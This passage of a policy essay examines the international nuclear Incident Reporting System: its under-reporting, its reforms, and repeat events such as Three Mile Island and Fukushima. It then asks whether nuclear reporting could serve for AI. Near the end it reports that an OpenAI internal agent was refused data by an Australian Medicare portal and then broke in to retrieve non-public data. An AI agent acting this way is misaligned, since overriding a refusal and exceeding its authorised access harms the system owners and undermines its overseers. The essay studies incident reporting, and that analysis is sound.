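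Findlay did not name the countries that never file, and the charge is hard to judge without their names. Suppose every reactor produced reports independently at the average rate of 0.18 a year. The chance that a country filed nothing over a given period would then be:

P(no reports) = e^(−0.18 × reactors × years)

A country with one reactor would have about a 40% chance of filing no reports in five years, even if its co-ordinator withheld nothing. A country with 20 reactors would have about a 3% chance of filing none in a given year, and practically no chance of filing none for three years in a row. Several IRS members have only one or two reactors, and Italy, which was a member when Findlay wrote, had none in operation. A lack of reports therefore proves little about countries like these, but it would be strong evidence of under-reporting by a country with a large fleet.

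The textbook *Nuclear Safety* makes a milder version of the complaint. It says that countries often contribute reports out of proportion to the number of plants they run, and attributes this to problems of local organisation.

According to Findlay, Richard Meserve told a forum in Vienna in September 2007 that regulators were reporting too few incidents to the IRS and saying too little about how they had used other countries' experience. Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, headed the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA. He warned that failing to learn from past events could keep nuclear power from fulfilling its promise.

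In its 2008 report *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (INSAG-23), INSAG found that countries did not follow the IRS guidelines as closely as they should. Some often failed to report valuable experience, or described it so poorly that readers abroad could not grasp the main points in time. When readers asked questions about a report, countries often gave no answer or an unsatisfactory one.

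INSAG acknowledged that countries might have motives for withholding information. Reporting can have real or imagined consequences, and a country may fear that its failures will make it look bad to the others. The system INSAG was describing was closed to the public, but keeping reports from the press does not protect a regulator from embarrassment in front of foreign regulators. Restricting access can therefore remove only part of the reason to withhold information.

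INSAG put as much weight on the reporting rules as on countries' motives. The 1998 guidelines contained reporting criteria but let each country choose which events to report. Many countries reported only events they considered significant for safety, so low-level events and near misses usually never reached the database. INSAG wanted co-ordinators to judge an event by the importance of its lessons, even if the event itself was minor. It also asked them to stop waiting until they had solved every problem, and to send a first report as soon as the country knew the facts, a second after its own assessment, and a third when it had decided on corrective action.

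INSAG's seventeen members came from regulators, research bodies and industry, and several would have seen the reports at first hand, so their criticism of their own colleagues deserves some trust. Their report shows that informed insiders saw a problem, but they published no figures by country, so it doesn't show how large the problem was.

### What has changed since 2008

The agencies acted on much of this advice. They had begun to revise the guidelines in August 2007, and the change of name in 2009 and the new guidelines of 2010 and 2022 followed. The Blue Book for 2012 to 2014 defines a "safety significant" event as one that meets any of three conditions:

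- it seriously reduced, or could have reduced, the plant's defence in depth;
- it holds important lessons that would help other countries prevent a serious event, including a repeat of the same event in worse conditions;
- it resembles an event already in the IRS but adds important new lessons.

Two of the three conditions concern lessons, which is close to what INSAG wanted. The IAEA has also replaced its general safety guide on the subject with *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, which gives regulators and operators more advice on analysing and reporting events.

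The number of reports hardly changed after the reforms, averaging 86 a year from 2006 to 2008 and 83 a year from 2009 to 2018. If countries had begun reporting their near misses, the number should have risen sharply. INSAG had also asked for more reports about management, training and safety culture, yet the number of reports involving human performance stayed at around 50 a year from 2008 to 2017.

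The IAEA's earlier decision to move the system to the web, in 2006, may have done more. It made reports easier to send and read, and the IRS received an average of 84 reports a year from 2006 to 2018, up from 71 a year from 2000 to 2005. The timing could be a coincidence, but a co-ordinator with little time would probably notice an easier procedure sooner than a better definition.

The Blue Books of 2012, 2018 and 2020 all state in nearly the same words that national organisations must allocate enough resources for timely reporting. The problem may persist, or the editors may simply have reused the sentence. The reports may also have improved in quality while their number stayed the same, since the IAEA now reviews the coding of each one, but outsiders cannot check this.

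### Why the number is low

The number of reports fell even though the number of operating reactors rose. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2020*, an independent annual survey, puts the historic peak at 438 operating reactors in 2002, the year in which the IRS received the fewest reports. In 1988, when more than 408 reactors were operating, the IRS received 178 reports. The number of reports per reactor therefore fell by about two-thirds in fourteen years.

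Part of the fall in IRS reports probably reflects safer plants, and would have happened even if every country had reported faithfully. INSAG thought that operating safety had improved markedly over time. In the United States, where the law requires reporting, the NRC's estimate of yearly reports has also fallen, although the NRC dropped some of its requirements too.

But better safety cannot account for the whole pattern. The IRS received 119 reports in 1999 and 76 in 2000, a fall too large for one year's safety improvements to explain. A change in reporting practice is a more plausible cause. Co-ordinators may have become more selective after the new guidelines came out in 1998, or a single large country may have reported less. The agencies do not publish the figures by country that would show which.

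The NEA and IAEA warn that report counts do not measure safety. The fall in reports since the 1980s therefore doesn't prove that plants have improved, and a country's long list of reports isn't evidence that its plants are dangerous.

The threshold for reporting is probably the main reason the number is so low. Co-ordinators are supposed to send events of international interest, and most of the faults that American operators must report are of little interest abroad. A high threshold also limits the work of reading and writing reports. If countries sent 1,600 reports a year, registered users would receive more than four e-mails a day, and many would stop opening them. Countries would spend about 130,000 hours a year writing the reports, at the 80 hours that the NRC allows for an American one.

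Still, countries apply a higher reporting threshold than the agencies ask for. The agencies have asked for reports of low-level events and near misses in every Blue Book since 2012, with no visible effect on the number submitted. The threshold is therefore partly deliberate and partly a result of countries not following the system's design.

The steady yearly count also suggests that countries report out of habit. If events of international interest happened at random, a count averaging 83 would typically vary by about nine in either direction (the square root of 83). From 2009 to 2018 it stayed between 77 and 86 in every year except 2014, when it was 98, and it did not rise in the year of the Fukushima accident. Many co-ordinators may send a customary two or three reports a year, choosing the most suitable events. This evidence is weak, because ten years is a short period and 2014 does not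 fit the pattern.

WANO may have taken over some of the reporting, since the IRS figures began to fall soon after WANO was founded in 1989. A co-ordinator who knows that operators abroad will hear of a fault from WANO has less reason to write it up for the IRS. But the comparison between 1,000 reports and 88 is a poor guide to how many events the IRS is missing, since the two systems have different thresholds and authors. An operator can send its peers a short account of a minor fault without asking a regulator to assess it. Some operating experience may also go to the NEA's specialised databases instead of the IRS. INSAG listed separate projects on fires, pipe failures and failures with a common cause, most of them open to a limited number of countries.

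Duplication is harmless for operators, who can read WANO's reports. But regulators can't read them, so foreign regulators and the topical studies that draw on the IRS miss any event reported only to WANO. INSAG accepted that confidentiality made WANO's reports more useful, but urged WANO to share the key lessons with regulators and international organisations.

These explanations overlap, and the published totals cannot say how much each contributes. The following data would help.

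| Data | What they would test | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| IRS reports by country and year | Whether countries with large fleets are silent | The agencies have them but do not publish them |
| IRS reports matched with events at INES Level 2 or above | Whether serious events are missing | The IRS list is closed, and the public INES site covers only the past year |
| IRS reports matched with American and German event lists | How high each country sets its threshold | The national lists are public; the IRS list is not |
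| WANO reports by year and type | Whether operators tell WANO what co-ordinators leave out | Findlay's total for 2006 is public; WANO's reports are confidential |

A regulator with access to the IRS could make the comparison with the American list without any new reporting, and could publish the percentages without revealing the content of any restricted report.

### Treating silence as a breach of the treaty

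Findlay argues that a state that fails to report and share experience could be regarded as breaching the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because Article 19 requires parties to share "important" experience through "existing mechanisms".

The argument works best against a state that shares nothing by any route. A state that sends one report in five years can say that only one event was important, and a state whose operators report to WANO can say that it uses an existing mechanism. The Convention leaves both judgements largely to the state. It does not bind Iran, which is not a party.

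The review meetings could still make the obligation more concrete. INSAG noted that all the parties had declared at these meetings that they had operating experience programmes, yet events kept recurring. Asking whether a programme exists is too easy a question, so parties could instead ask how many event reports the regulator received at home, how many it sent to the IRS, and how the co-ordinator chose them. They already exchange thousands of written questions before each meeting, so this would need no amendment to the treaty.

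The agencies could also publish more about who reports. They decline to compare countries, saying that the IRS exists to share lessons. That is a sensible reason not to publish a table of totals, but a weaker reason not to name countries with operating reactors that have sent nothing for, say, five years. Limiting the list to countries with large fleets would avoid embarrassing a country whose only reactor had no events to report. However, a country might send one trivial report every five years to stay off the list.

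### Mandatory reports and audits

A stricter remedy would require countries to report every event at or above a fixed threshold. The simplest threshold would be INES Level 2, since countries already rate those events and often announce them within a day. This rule would be easy to state and would need few extra reports, but it would leave out the near misses and minor events that INSAG most wanted. It would also give countries another reason to rate a doubtful event at Level 1. Lowering the threshold would solve this only if someone outside the country could check what had happened, because operators' minor faults rarely become public.

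Findlay compares the IAEA with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel. ICAO checks how well each member state applies its safety standards through mandatory audits, with follow-up visits to see whether the state has corrected the weaknesses. When Findlay wrote, ICAO was moving to continuous monitoring, using information from states and from others inside and outside the organisation. Member states had agreed to all this after several years of negotiation.

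He finds strong similarities between the two industries. Governments regulate both closely, companies compete fiercely across borders, and neither can operate without public trust. He concedes that aircraft, unlike reactors, move between countries, that nuclear companies treat more of their technology as commercially confidential, and that no crash of one or two aircraft could be as serious as a major nuclear accident.

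The most important difference may be that aircraft cross borders. A state can refuse airliners from a country with poor oversight, so governments have a practical way to enforce standards and a strong interest in audit results. A reactor stays in its own country, so other governments lack this leverage to impose stricter checks, even though the scale of a nuclear accident is a reason for them.

Audits of this kind might not find unreported events either. ICAO's auditors mainly examine a state's system of oversight. A nuclear version could show whether a regulator collects reports, has enough staff to analyse them and has clear rules for choosing which to send abroad. To find events that the co-ordinator had left out, the auditors would also need to compare a sample of domestic reports with those in the IRS.

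The IAEA has offered a voluntary service close to this since 2000. Its PROSPER missions review how well a reactor operator manages operating experience and recommend improvements, then return within 18 months if the state asks. Findlay found no public information on which states had used the service. The action plan that IAEA member states adopted after Fukushima did not mention it.

The same plan shows how far governments were from accepting compulsory inspection. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that states commit to voluntary, random peer reviews of a tenth of the world's reactors, or about 44 plants, over three years. Germany and Russia wanted mandatory reviews. China, Japan and the United States opposed them, the United States apparently on the advice of State Department lawyers. INPO was also opposed, because many American reactors would have been affected. The final text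 recommended that each state with nuclear plants host one OSART mission within three years and further missions voluntarily after that.

Money and staff were obstacles too. According to Findlay, even Amano's modest scheme would have taken 12 to 18 months to introduce and roughly doubled the budget for such reviews, and the industry would have struggled to release enough experienced people. An audit limited to operating experience would be cheaper, because the team could do much of its work at the regulator's office instead of spending weeks at each plant. Governments would still have to accept that outsiders may look for events that their own officials chose not to report.

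## Whether shared reports prevent repeat events

A report in the IRS can prevent a repeat event only if an engineer or official abroad reads it, sees that the same thing could happen at a plant at home, and gets the operator to change something. When an event repeats an earlier one, it may be because nobody reported the earlier event, nobody abroad read the report, or nobody acted on it. Persuading countries to send more reports helps only in the first case.

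### Repeats on the official record

The NEA and IAEA, which run the IRS, acknowledge that events recur. Consultants who reviewed the reports from 2015 to 2017 found some that resembled reports from earlier years, even though member countries share and review all reports. The agencies inferred that plants had not always carried out past corrective actions effectively. They did not say how many events were repeats.

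According to the NEA's 2006 booklet *Regulatory Challenges in Using Nuclear Operating Experience*, almost all the recent significant events that countries had reported at international meetings had happened before "in one form or another". The remedies were usually well known, but the information did not always reach the people who needed it, or operators did not apply the corrections rigorously.

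"In one form or another" is a loose standard, since any stuck valve repeats an earlier one if the events are described generally enough. The agencies' definition of a recurring event is stricter and is based on causes and safety significance. Countries are also asked to report recurrences to the IRS, so some repeats would appear in the database even if most lessons were being learned.

The 2015-2017 reports give better evidence of where the process fails. Consultants identified 38 reports, or 15% of the total, that involved poor use of operating experience or poor corrective action. In one case, two relief valves failed to close during a test because a circuit board had overheated. Similar overheating had been found a few years earlier, but the plant had not taken it into account because it happened at a different type of plant. Another plant fitted a brass valve to a steam system despite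 an industry notice that ammonia in steam attacks copper alloys. Staff had apparently ignored the notice because the steam system was not safety-related.

In a third case, a reactor shut down automatically after losing off-site power. A similar event had happened two years earlier, but the investigators had accepted an "unknown equipment cause", so the corrections did not address the fault.

A warning already existed in all three cases, so more reporting would not have helped. But these 38 reports cannot be used to estimate how often a missing report was to blame, because consultants would have had no reason to count an event as poor use of experience if nobody had ever warned of the fault.

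### What regulators do with foreign reports

NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) is the fullest official account of how regulators use reports from abroad. It includes the findings of a 2006 task group of regulators and international officials, which compared the IRS and similar systems with nine elements that the IAEA expects of a good national programme, from reporting and screening events to tracking corrective actions. The group listed strengths and weaknesses under each element and made 21 recommendations. A second group, formed in 2013, left those conclusions unchanged as a historical record, updated the background, and added regulators' descriptions of their own procedures from more than a dozen countries.

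The 2006 group found that the systems collected reports well but followed them up poorly. Countries seldom updated their reports with later corrective actions or changes in regulation, and nobody knew whether other plants exposed to the same fault had made the same repairs. Participation was uneven. The group also saw signs that national staff selected reports by seriousness and reactor type and overlooked general lessons, as the plant with the overheated circuit board had done.

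By 2013 the IRS database could store follow-up actions and had a better search function, and the European Clearinghouse had been operating since 2008. National practice still varied widely, as these examples from the NEA update show.

| Country | Who assessed IRS reports | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Experts from the regulator, who met monthly | They graded each report from 0 (no action) to 4 (already good practice in Finland). Grade 3 meant that Finland had to act, and the group followed the work in its meetings |
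| Germany | GRS, an expert body working for the federal government | It sent monthly assessments to regulators and operators. For events that mattered to other plants it wrote recommendations, operators commented on them, and the states reported what had been done |
| France | IRSN, the regulator's technical adviser | It picked out events that could happen at French plants, for discussion at quarterly meetings |
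| Japan | Staff of the regulator | A committee that included one of the regulator's commissioners considered whether to propose action |
| Russia | VNIIAES, a support body for the operator | It translated and distributed the reports it considered relevant |
| Hungary | A safety assessment group at the regulator | It had no systematic method yet |
| Netherlands | The regulator, with two employees assigned to operating experience | It screened only major events and issues important to the country's single operating plant |

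Some of this variation reflects the size of each country's nuclear industry. But the IRS receives fewer than two reports a week, so even a small regulator could read them all. Deciding what each report means for a particular plant takes longer, and Finland used 16 rotating experts from different technical fields for this.

Germany came closest to a complete cycle, because the people who wrote the recommendations learned what plants had actually done. However, the regulators wrote these accounts about their own work, and they described procedures rather than results. The Finnish account omits how many reports received a grade of 3 and whether anyone found the suspected fault.

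*Regulatory Experience Feedback Management*, a later IAEA draft safety guide that was in committee review in late 2025, covers what regulators learn from their own licensing and inspection work rather than what plants learn from running reactors. Under the draft, regulators would record why they set a finding aside, check whether a similar one had come up before, and name the staff responsible for each action. The same practices would help with IRS reports, because a later investigator could see who had dismissed a warning and why.

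Japan uses IRS lessons in its inspections, so an inspector can check whether a plant has made a change, which a committee in Tokyo cannot do from documents. Kataoka's short account of the practice contains no figures on how many foreign reports have led to an inspection or a repair.

Official investigations of major accidents offer a closer view, because investigators could question the people who had received the warnings.

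### A stuck valve before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, letting water escape from the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of a reactor's cooling water. Instruments showed the pressuriser filling up, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. They realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

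Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, on a reactor also designed by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators drew the same wrong conclusion from the same misleading instrument. This time the reactor had been running at almost full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

John Kemeny's presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had looked into the Davis-Besse event. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned colleagues in writing that the same sequence at full power could well have damaged the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official had also pointed out that operators might be misled in this way. Specialists had received and understood the report, but neither organisation acted on it by telling the other plants what their operators should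 do.

A relief valve had also stuck open in 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland, where the operators dealt with it within minutes. Westinghouse, the American company that designed the reactor, knew about the event, but American rules did not require it to report events at foreign plants, according to the NRC's inquiry after Three Mile Island. An international system would have filled that gap, but the NEA did not approve the idea of one until 1978. A Swiss report probably would not have changed the outcome, because the NRC already had a report from Ohio and had not used it to warn operators.

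### Cracked nozzles at Bugey and Davis-Besse

In 1991 a pressure test at the French plant Bugey revealed a leak in the reactor vessel's head, the steel lid through which the control rods pass. One of the nozzles that hold the control rod mechanisms had cracked through. It was made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy common in pressurised water reactors around the world. The operator, EDF, checked its other reactors, found more cracks and began replacing the heads.

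The NRC heard the news and started work on the problem that same year. In 1993 it decided that the cracks were not an immediate danger. It expected them to run along the nozzles, which would leak for some time before they could break, and expected staff inspecting the head to see the leak before it did much harm. In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which were more dangerous because a nozzle could snap off. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their heads by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002.

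When workers finally inspected the head at Davis-Besse, they found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. Boric acid deposits had been building up on the head for years, and the staff had not fully cleaned it or examined the metal underneath.

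The NRC's task force on the lessons of the event concluded in 2002 that the NRC, the operator and the industry had not adequately reviewed, assessed and followed up relevant operating experience. Reporting had again worked, because the news from Bugey reached the NRC more than ten years before the event, whichever channel carried it. The NRC drew a defensible conclusion from the news, but that conclusion depended on staff at each plant keeping the head clean enough to see a leak, and the NRC did not make sure that they did.

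Although France and the United States had the same facts, EDF spent heavily on new reactor vessel heads, while American operators mostly waited for visible leaks. Other countries can learn about a hazard from a shared report, but each still has to decide how much to spend on it.

### Floods at Blayais and Fukushima Daiichi

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais plant in south-western France. The water spread through underground passages and unsealed openings and disabled some of the cooling and emergency pumps at two reactors. The high tide, storm surge and waves together exceeded what the designers had allowed for. Backup equipment failed along with the main equipment because both stood low in the same buildings. The French authorities made their findings public, and EDF reassessed the flood protection of all its plants.

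Japan had similar warnings about its own plants. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded a pump house at the Madras plant in India, and in 2006 the Japanese regulator, NISA, ran a study group on flooding with operators. The group learned that a tsunami one metre above ground level at Unit 5 of Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power to the unit. In 2008 the operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres there, well above the ground the reactors stood on. It asked for further study instead of building defences.

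The commission that Japan's parliament appointed after the 2011 accident found that TEPCO and the regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could black out the plant. Yet TEPCO did not protect the plant, and NISA did not require it to.

It is less clear whether anyone in Japan had read the French reports closely. Blayais had suffered a river flood in a storm, while Japan's worry was tsunamis, so a reader looking for the same hazard would have had reason to put the reports aside. But the useful lesson applied to floods from any source. The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima accident noted that earlier events around the world had already shown how flooding could disable safety systems.

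Some plants still had unsealed openings years after both floods. In the report that the NEA and IAEA summarised in 2020, water from the clogged pipe also spread through such openings.

### The reviews after Forsmark

On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard outside Unit 1 of Forsmark, in Sweden, sent a voltage surge into the plant, disabling two of the four battery-backed power supplies. Two of the four emergency diesel generators depended on those supplies, so they started but could not deliver electricity. The operators lost some of their displays for about 20 minutes, until they connected the generators by hand. All four supplies had the same design, so the surge could have disabled them all.

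After the Forsmark event, regulators in many countries asked their operators whether the same could happen at their plants. The NRC sent American operators a notice on 17 August, just over three weeks after the event. The NEA later brought electrical specialists together to examine how plants cope with surges like the one at Forsmark. In the NEA update, the Slovak regulator mentions an IAEA and NEA study of how countries responded to Forsmark, and describes such studies as part of the IRS exchange.

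The IRS therefore helped regulators compare their responses, but it was probably not how they first learned of the event. Press reports and direct contacts between regulators were faster than a system that allows a month for a preliminary report. Regulators responded quickly in large part because the event was widely publicized, and most faults described in IRS reports never get that publicity.

No later event is known to have repeated the 2006 failure in full. This could be because the reviews worked or because such surges are rare. The reviews did not protect plants against other electrical faults. In January 2012 the Byron plant in Illinois lost one of the three phases of its outside power supply, and its protective equipment did not detect the fault. The NRC published a bulletin about it that July. Ten months later, in May 2013, a similar fault occurred at Forsmark, the site of the 2006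 failure. Unit 3 lost two phases during a shutdown, and its emergency diesels did not start automatically.

### The vessel flaws at Doel

In the summer of 2012, an ultrasonic inspection of Unit 3 at Belgium's Doel plant found thousands of small flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel. Specialists identified them as hydrogen flakes, cracks that form when hydrogen stays trapped in a large piece of steel as it cools. The operator had been looking for a different type of crack, which inspectors had found at Tricastin in France, so French experience led indirectly to the Belgian discovery.

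A Dutch company, by then long closed, had forged the vessel and supplied about twenty other reactors in Europe and the Americas. The Belgian regulator contacted its foreign counterparts directly and invited them to a meeting in Brussels on 16 August, within weeks of the discovery. In 2013 the association of western European regulators recommended that its members check their vessels' manufacturing records and, where necessary, inspect the steel. Even the Dutch regulator, which paid little attention to most foreign events, singled out this issue.

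In 2015 the resulting inspections found hundreds of flaws in the vessel of Beznau 1. The reactor stayed shut until 2018, when the Swiss regulator accepted that the flaws were aluminium oxide inclusions that did not endanger safety.

Any IRS report on Doel would have given regulators useful technical detail, but they had already begun their reviews without it. The case was also unusually easy to act on, because every regulator could look up who had forged its vessels and none could risk being wrong about a component that has no backup. When the lesson is about poor supervision of contractors, regulators have no similar way to look up which plants are affected.

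The reviews may not have prevented an accident. In late 2015 the Belgian regulator allowed Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which had similar flaws, to restart because it judged their vessels strong enough. If it was right, even the two reactors with the worst known flaws were not close to failing, and the reviews elsewhere provided reassurance rather than preventing an accident.

### Why prevention is hard to prove

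If an engineer reads about the clogged pipe, inspects a similar one and clears it, nobody files an IRS report because no event has occurred. Repeat events do get reported, so the database accumulates evidence of failed learning but almost none of successful learning.

Researchers have no comparison group for measuring the effect of the IRS. Almost every country that generates nuclear power belongs to it, and operators everywhere can read WANO's reports, so no set of reactors runs without shared experience. At Forsmark, operators could have heard the news from their regulator, from WANO or from a newspaper, and a researcher could not separate the effect of the IRS from that of the other sources.

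Trends over time do little to show whether shared reports prevent repeat events. The NEA update attributes much of the fall in accident precursors since earlier decades to lessons from operating experience. That is plausible, but operators were improving their equipment and training over the same period for other reasons, some of them commercial. NEA's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009) concludes that the level of safety in member countries is probably much the same, but that this is difficult to prove quantitatively. If regulators cannot measure how safety differs between countries, they will struggle to measure how much reading one another's reports improves it.

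Even a perfect experiment would take a long time, because serious events are rare. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's estimate was about one event a year worldwide that costs at least $20 million. Suppose that sharing reports prevents a fraction p of such events, and that researchers could observe the world for T years without sharing and T years with it. They would expect pT fewer events in the second period. If events occur at random, the difference between the two counts would vary by chance by about √((2 − p)T). For the effect to be twice as large as this random variation, the researchers would need:

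T = 4(2 − p) / p²

If sharing prevented half of all such events, proving it statistically would take 24 years of records with sharing and 24 without. If it prevented a fifth, which would still be worthwhile, proof would take 180 years of each. The lack of statistical proof is therefore not evidence that the IRS fails, but accident counts will never be able to prove that it works.

Case studies cannot show how often organisations act on the warnings they receive, because researchers choose cases for their outcomes. Three Mile Island and Fukushima are famous because warnings went unheeded, and nobody has written a history of the warnings that plants heeded. The three failures do show that timely reporting is not enough to prevent repeat events, since in each case the organisations responsible had the essential information at least a year before the event.

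Counting smaller results would be more informative. After each IRS report about a faulty part, regulators could record how many plants had the part, how many inspected it and how many found the same fault. Each fault found this way may have been a failure prevented, but some plants would have caught it in routine tests anyway. Researchers would therefore also need to know how often plants that had not yet read the report found the fault, and they might be able to make that comparison because countries read reports at different speeds. Germany and Finland already collected some of this information in 2015, in operators' comments on recommendations and in the grades for each report.

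Researchers could also study repeat events to find out whether an earlier report existed, whether the plant had received it, and why staff had done nothing or too little. Regulators with access to the IRS could begin with the 38 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The 2006 task group recommended something similar, an annual review of whether international analyses of events were useful and whether anyone had carried out their recommendations. In the 2015 update, the NEA working group adopted principles for its future work that commit it to sharing events, spreading information and presenting countries' progress, but do not mention the annual review.

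## Whether the conditions that hold in nuclear power hold for AI

Ortega bases his argument for borrowing nuclear rules on severity. He groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst accident in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason to want incident reports, but it doesn't show that the nuclear way of sharing them would work for AI. The IRS depends on features of the nuclear industry that have little to do with how dangerous reactors are:

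- a regulator in each country licenses the operators and already receives their reports;
- each event has one site and one responsible state;
- many similar plants can use the same lesson;
- operators seldom compete with one another across borders;
- governments have agreed, at least roughly, what to report.

### A regulator that already receives reports

The IRS depends on reporting within each country, and operators report because the regulator can take away their licence. In most countries, including the United States, a company does not need a licence to train or run an AI model. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, raised this problem about the alert system that the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026. He said both would first need domestic systems that require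 major companies to report serious incidents.

Governments can require incident reporting without licensing the organisations that must report, though. American states do this for data breaches, which organisations of every kind must report. AI rules have started to do the same. Ezell and colleagues point to European and Chinese regulations that require some incident reporting, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. These rules are still limited. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, a draft EU code called for developers to do root cause analysis, but the EU had not described how to do it. The Californian definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it excludes most near misses.

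Licensing also helps a regulator notice what an operator leaves out, because inspectors visit the plant and some of them work there. An AI agency with only a reporting law would depend on what each company looked for in its own records. In 2026 OpenAI searched records of old runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website nearly eight weeks earlier. The government's systems had not detected the break-in. If OpenAI had deleted the records or not searched them, probably nobody would have known. Ezell and colleagues' proposal that developers keep activity logs therefore matters even more than the equivalent rule would at a nuclear plant, where an event such as a flooded room is easy to notice.

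### An event in two countries

When a pipe floods an electrical building at a nuclear plant, the operator, the damaged equipment, the witnesses and the regulator are all in one country, so it is clear which co-ordinator should write the report. An AI agent can act in a country where its developer has no staff and no regulator, and the Australian case shows how much this complicates reporting.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, looked for figures on a portal that gives researchers aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused it some of the information, and the agent then gained unauthorised access and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described the data as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and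 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Published accounts date the breach to either 18 or 19 June. Both dates are right, because it was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia and still 18 June in California. The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. Most of its dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request.

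| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
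| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

### Which state would report, and by when

The country where an event occurs submits the IRS report. For the Medicare breach, that could be Australia, where the portal is, or the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and neither could complete the report alone.

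| Part of an IRS main report | What has become public | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the plant (here, the AI system) | An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models | OpenAI |
| Narrative | The agent's task, the portal's refusal and the entry | OpenAI, from its logs, and Services Australia, from the portal's records |
| Safety assessment | No sign of access to patient records; the portal is separate from the main Medicare system | Australian investigators |
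| Root cause | OpenAI's statement that its models took actions it did not intend | OpenAI |
| Corrective actions | Australia is to move the data to a newer platform and has set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents | Both |

The developer's home country is the better choice to write the main report, because only its government can easily order the company to hand over logs. But it may also want to protect the company. The affected country has the opposite bias and should add its own account, so that readers can compare the two. Nuclear reports lack this check, because the government that supervised the plant also files the report. Ortega similarly suggests that an American reporting system might also need a way for users and companies that build on a model to report incidents.

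Copying the IRS rule on observers would be a mistake for an AI reporting system. Australia has never had a nuclear power plant and was not among the members that the NEA and IAEA listed in 2020. Under the OECD's 1983 rules, it could have joined as an observer, and observers only read reports. That limit is sensible for reactors, but a country with no frontier AI developer can still have an AI incident. If it joined only as an observer, the system would not receive its account of the harm.

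The one-month deadline for a preliminary report is no easier to apply, because the month could start on any of three dates. A month from the event ended on 19 July, before OpenAI knew about the breach. A month from 12 August, by when OpenAI had identified the breach, ended on 12 September. The company's e-mail arrived two days before that, so this deadline would have allowed the delay that deeply disappointed Anthony Albanese, the prime minister. A month from 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the weakness, would end on 15 October.

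This comparison is too favourable to OpenAI, because the one-month limit in nuclear power applies to the co-ordinator, and operators have to tell their own regulator much sooner. Ortega's 24-hour limit, had it applied, would have required a notice by 13 August, four weeks before the e-mail. It would not have covered this agent, because he wrote his proposal for publicly released models and mentions internal use only as a possible extension. An AI reporting rule needs to cover internal agents explicitly and to start the clock when the developer's staff first record the event.

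The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI's e-mail sat in a public tip inbox for a day and a half, and it took nine days for the news to reach the officials responsible for cyber security and AI safety. A named national co-ordinator whose address every developer had would probably have removed most of that delay. Appointing one is the easiest part of the IRS to copy, and in this case it would have helped the most.

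### Who would read the report, and what the public would see

An IRS report goes to registered users in all the member countries. The main readers of a report on the Medicare breach would be other developers and organisations with similar portals. The developers would want to know why the agent carried on after the portal had refused it, and why nobody noticed at the time. The organisations would want to know about the weakness so that they could fix it. Most of these organisations are health departments, statistics offices and universities, which no AI agency supervises, so far more people would need to know than for a reactor event.

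Sending a preliminary report would also be more dangerous. If one had gone out on 10 September, dozens of governments could have learned of a weakness that Services Australia had not yet confirmed or repaired. The agencies would have to leave the weakness out of the first report, or send that report only to selected readers, as the old Confidential class of the IRS allowed.

The public would see an announcement like those for INES, with the developer's name, the portal, the date and a severity level, which would be low because the agent did no known harm. The INES target for an announcement is 24 hours, whereas Australians waited two weeks after the e-mail. OpenAI was not causing the delay by then, as the released messages show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready to.

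The messages also changed the public account. In September Marles said that the agent's contacts with other Australian websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from that institute. The IRS was built to collect near misses like this one, so a good restricted report would have included it. But the public learned of it only because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. Freedom-of-information laws often let a government withhold what another government has told it in confidence. If the account had come to Canberra from Washington through a restricted database, it might have stayed secret.

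### Deciding what to report

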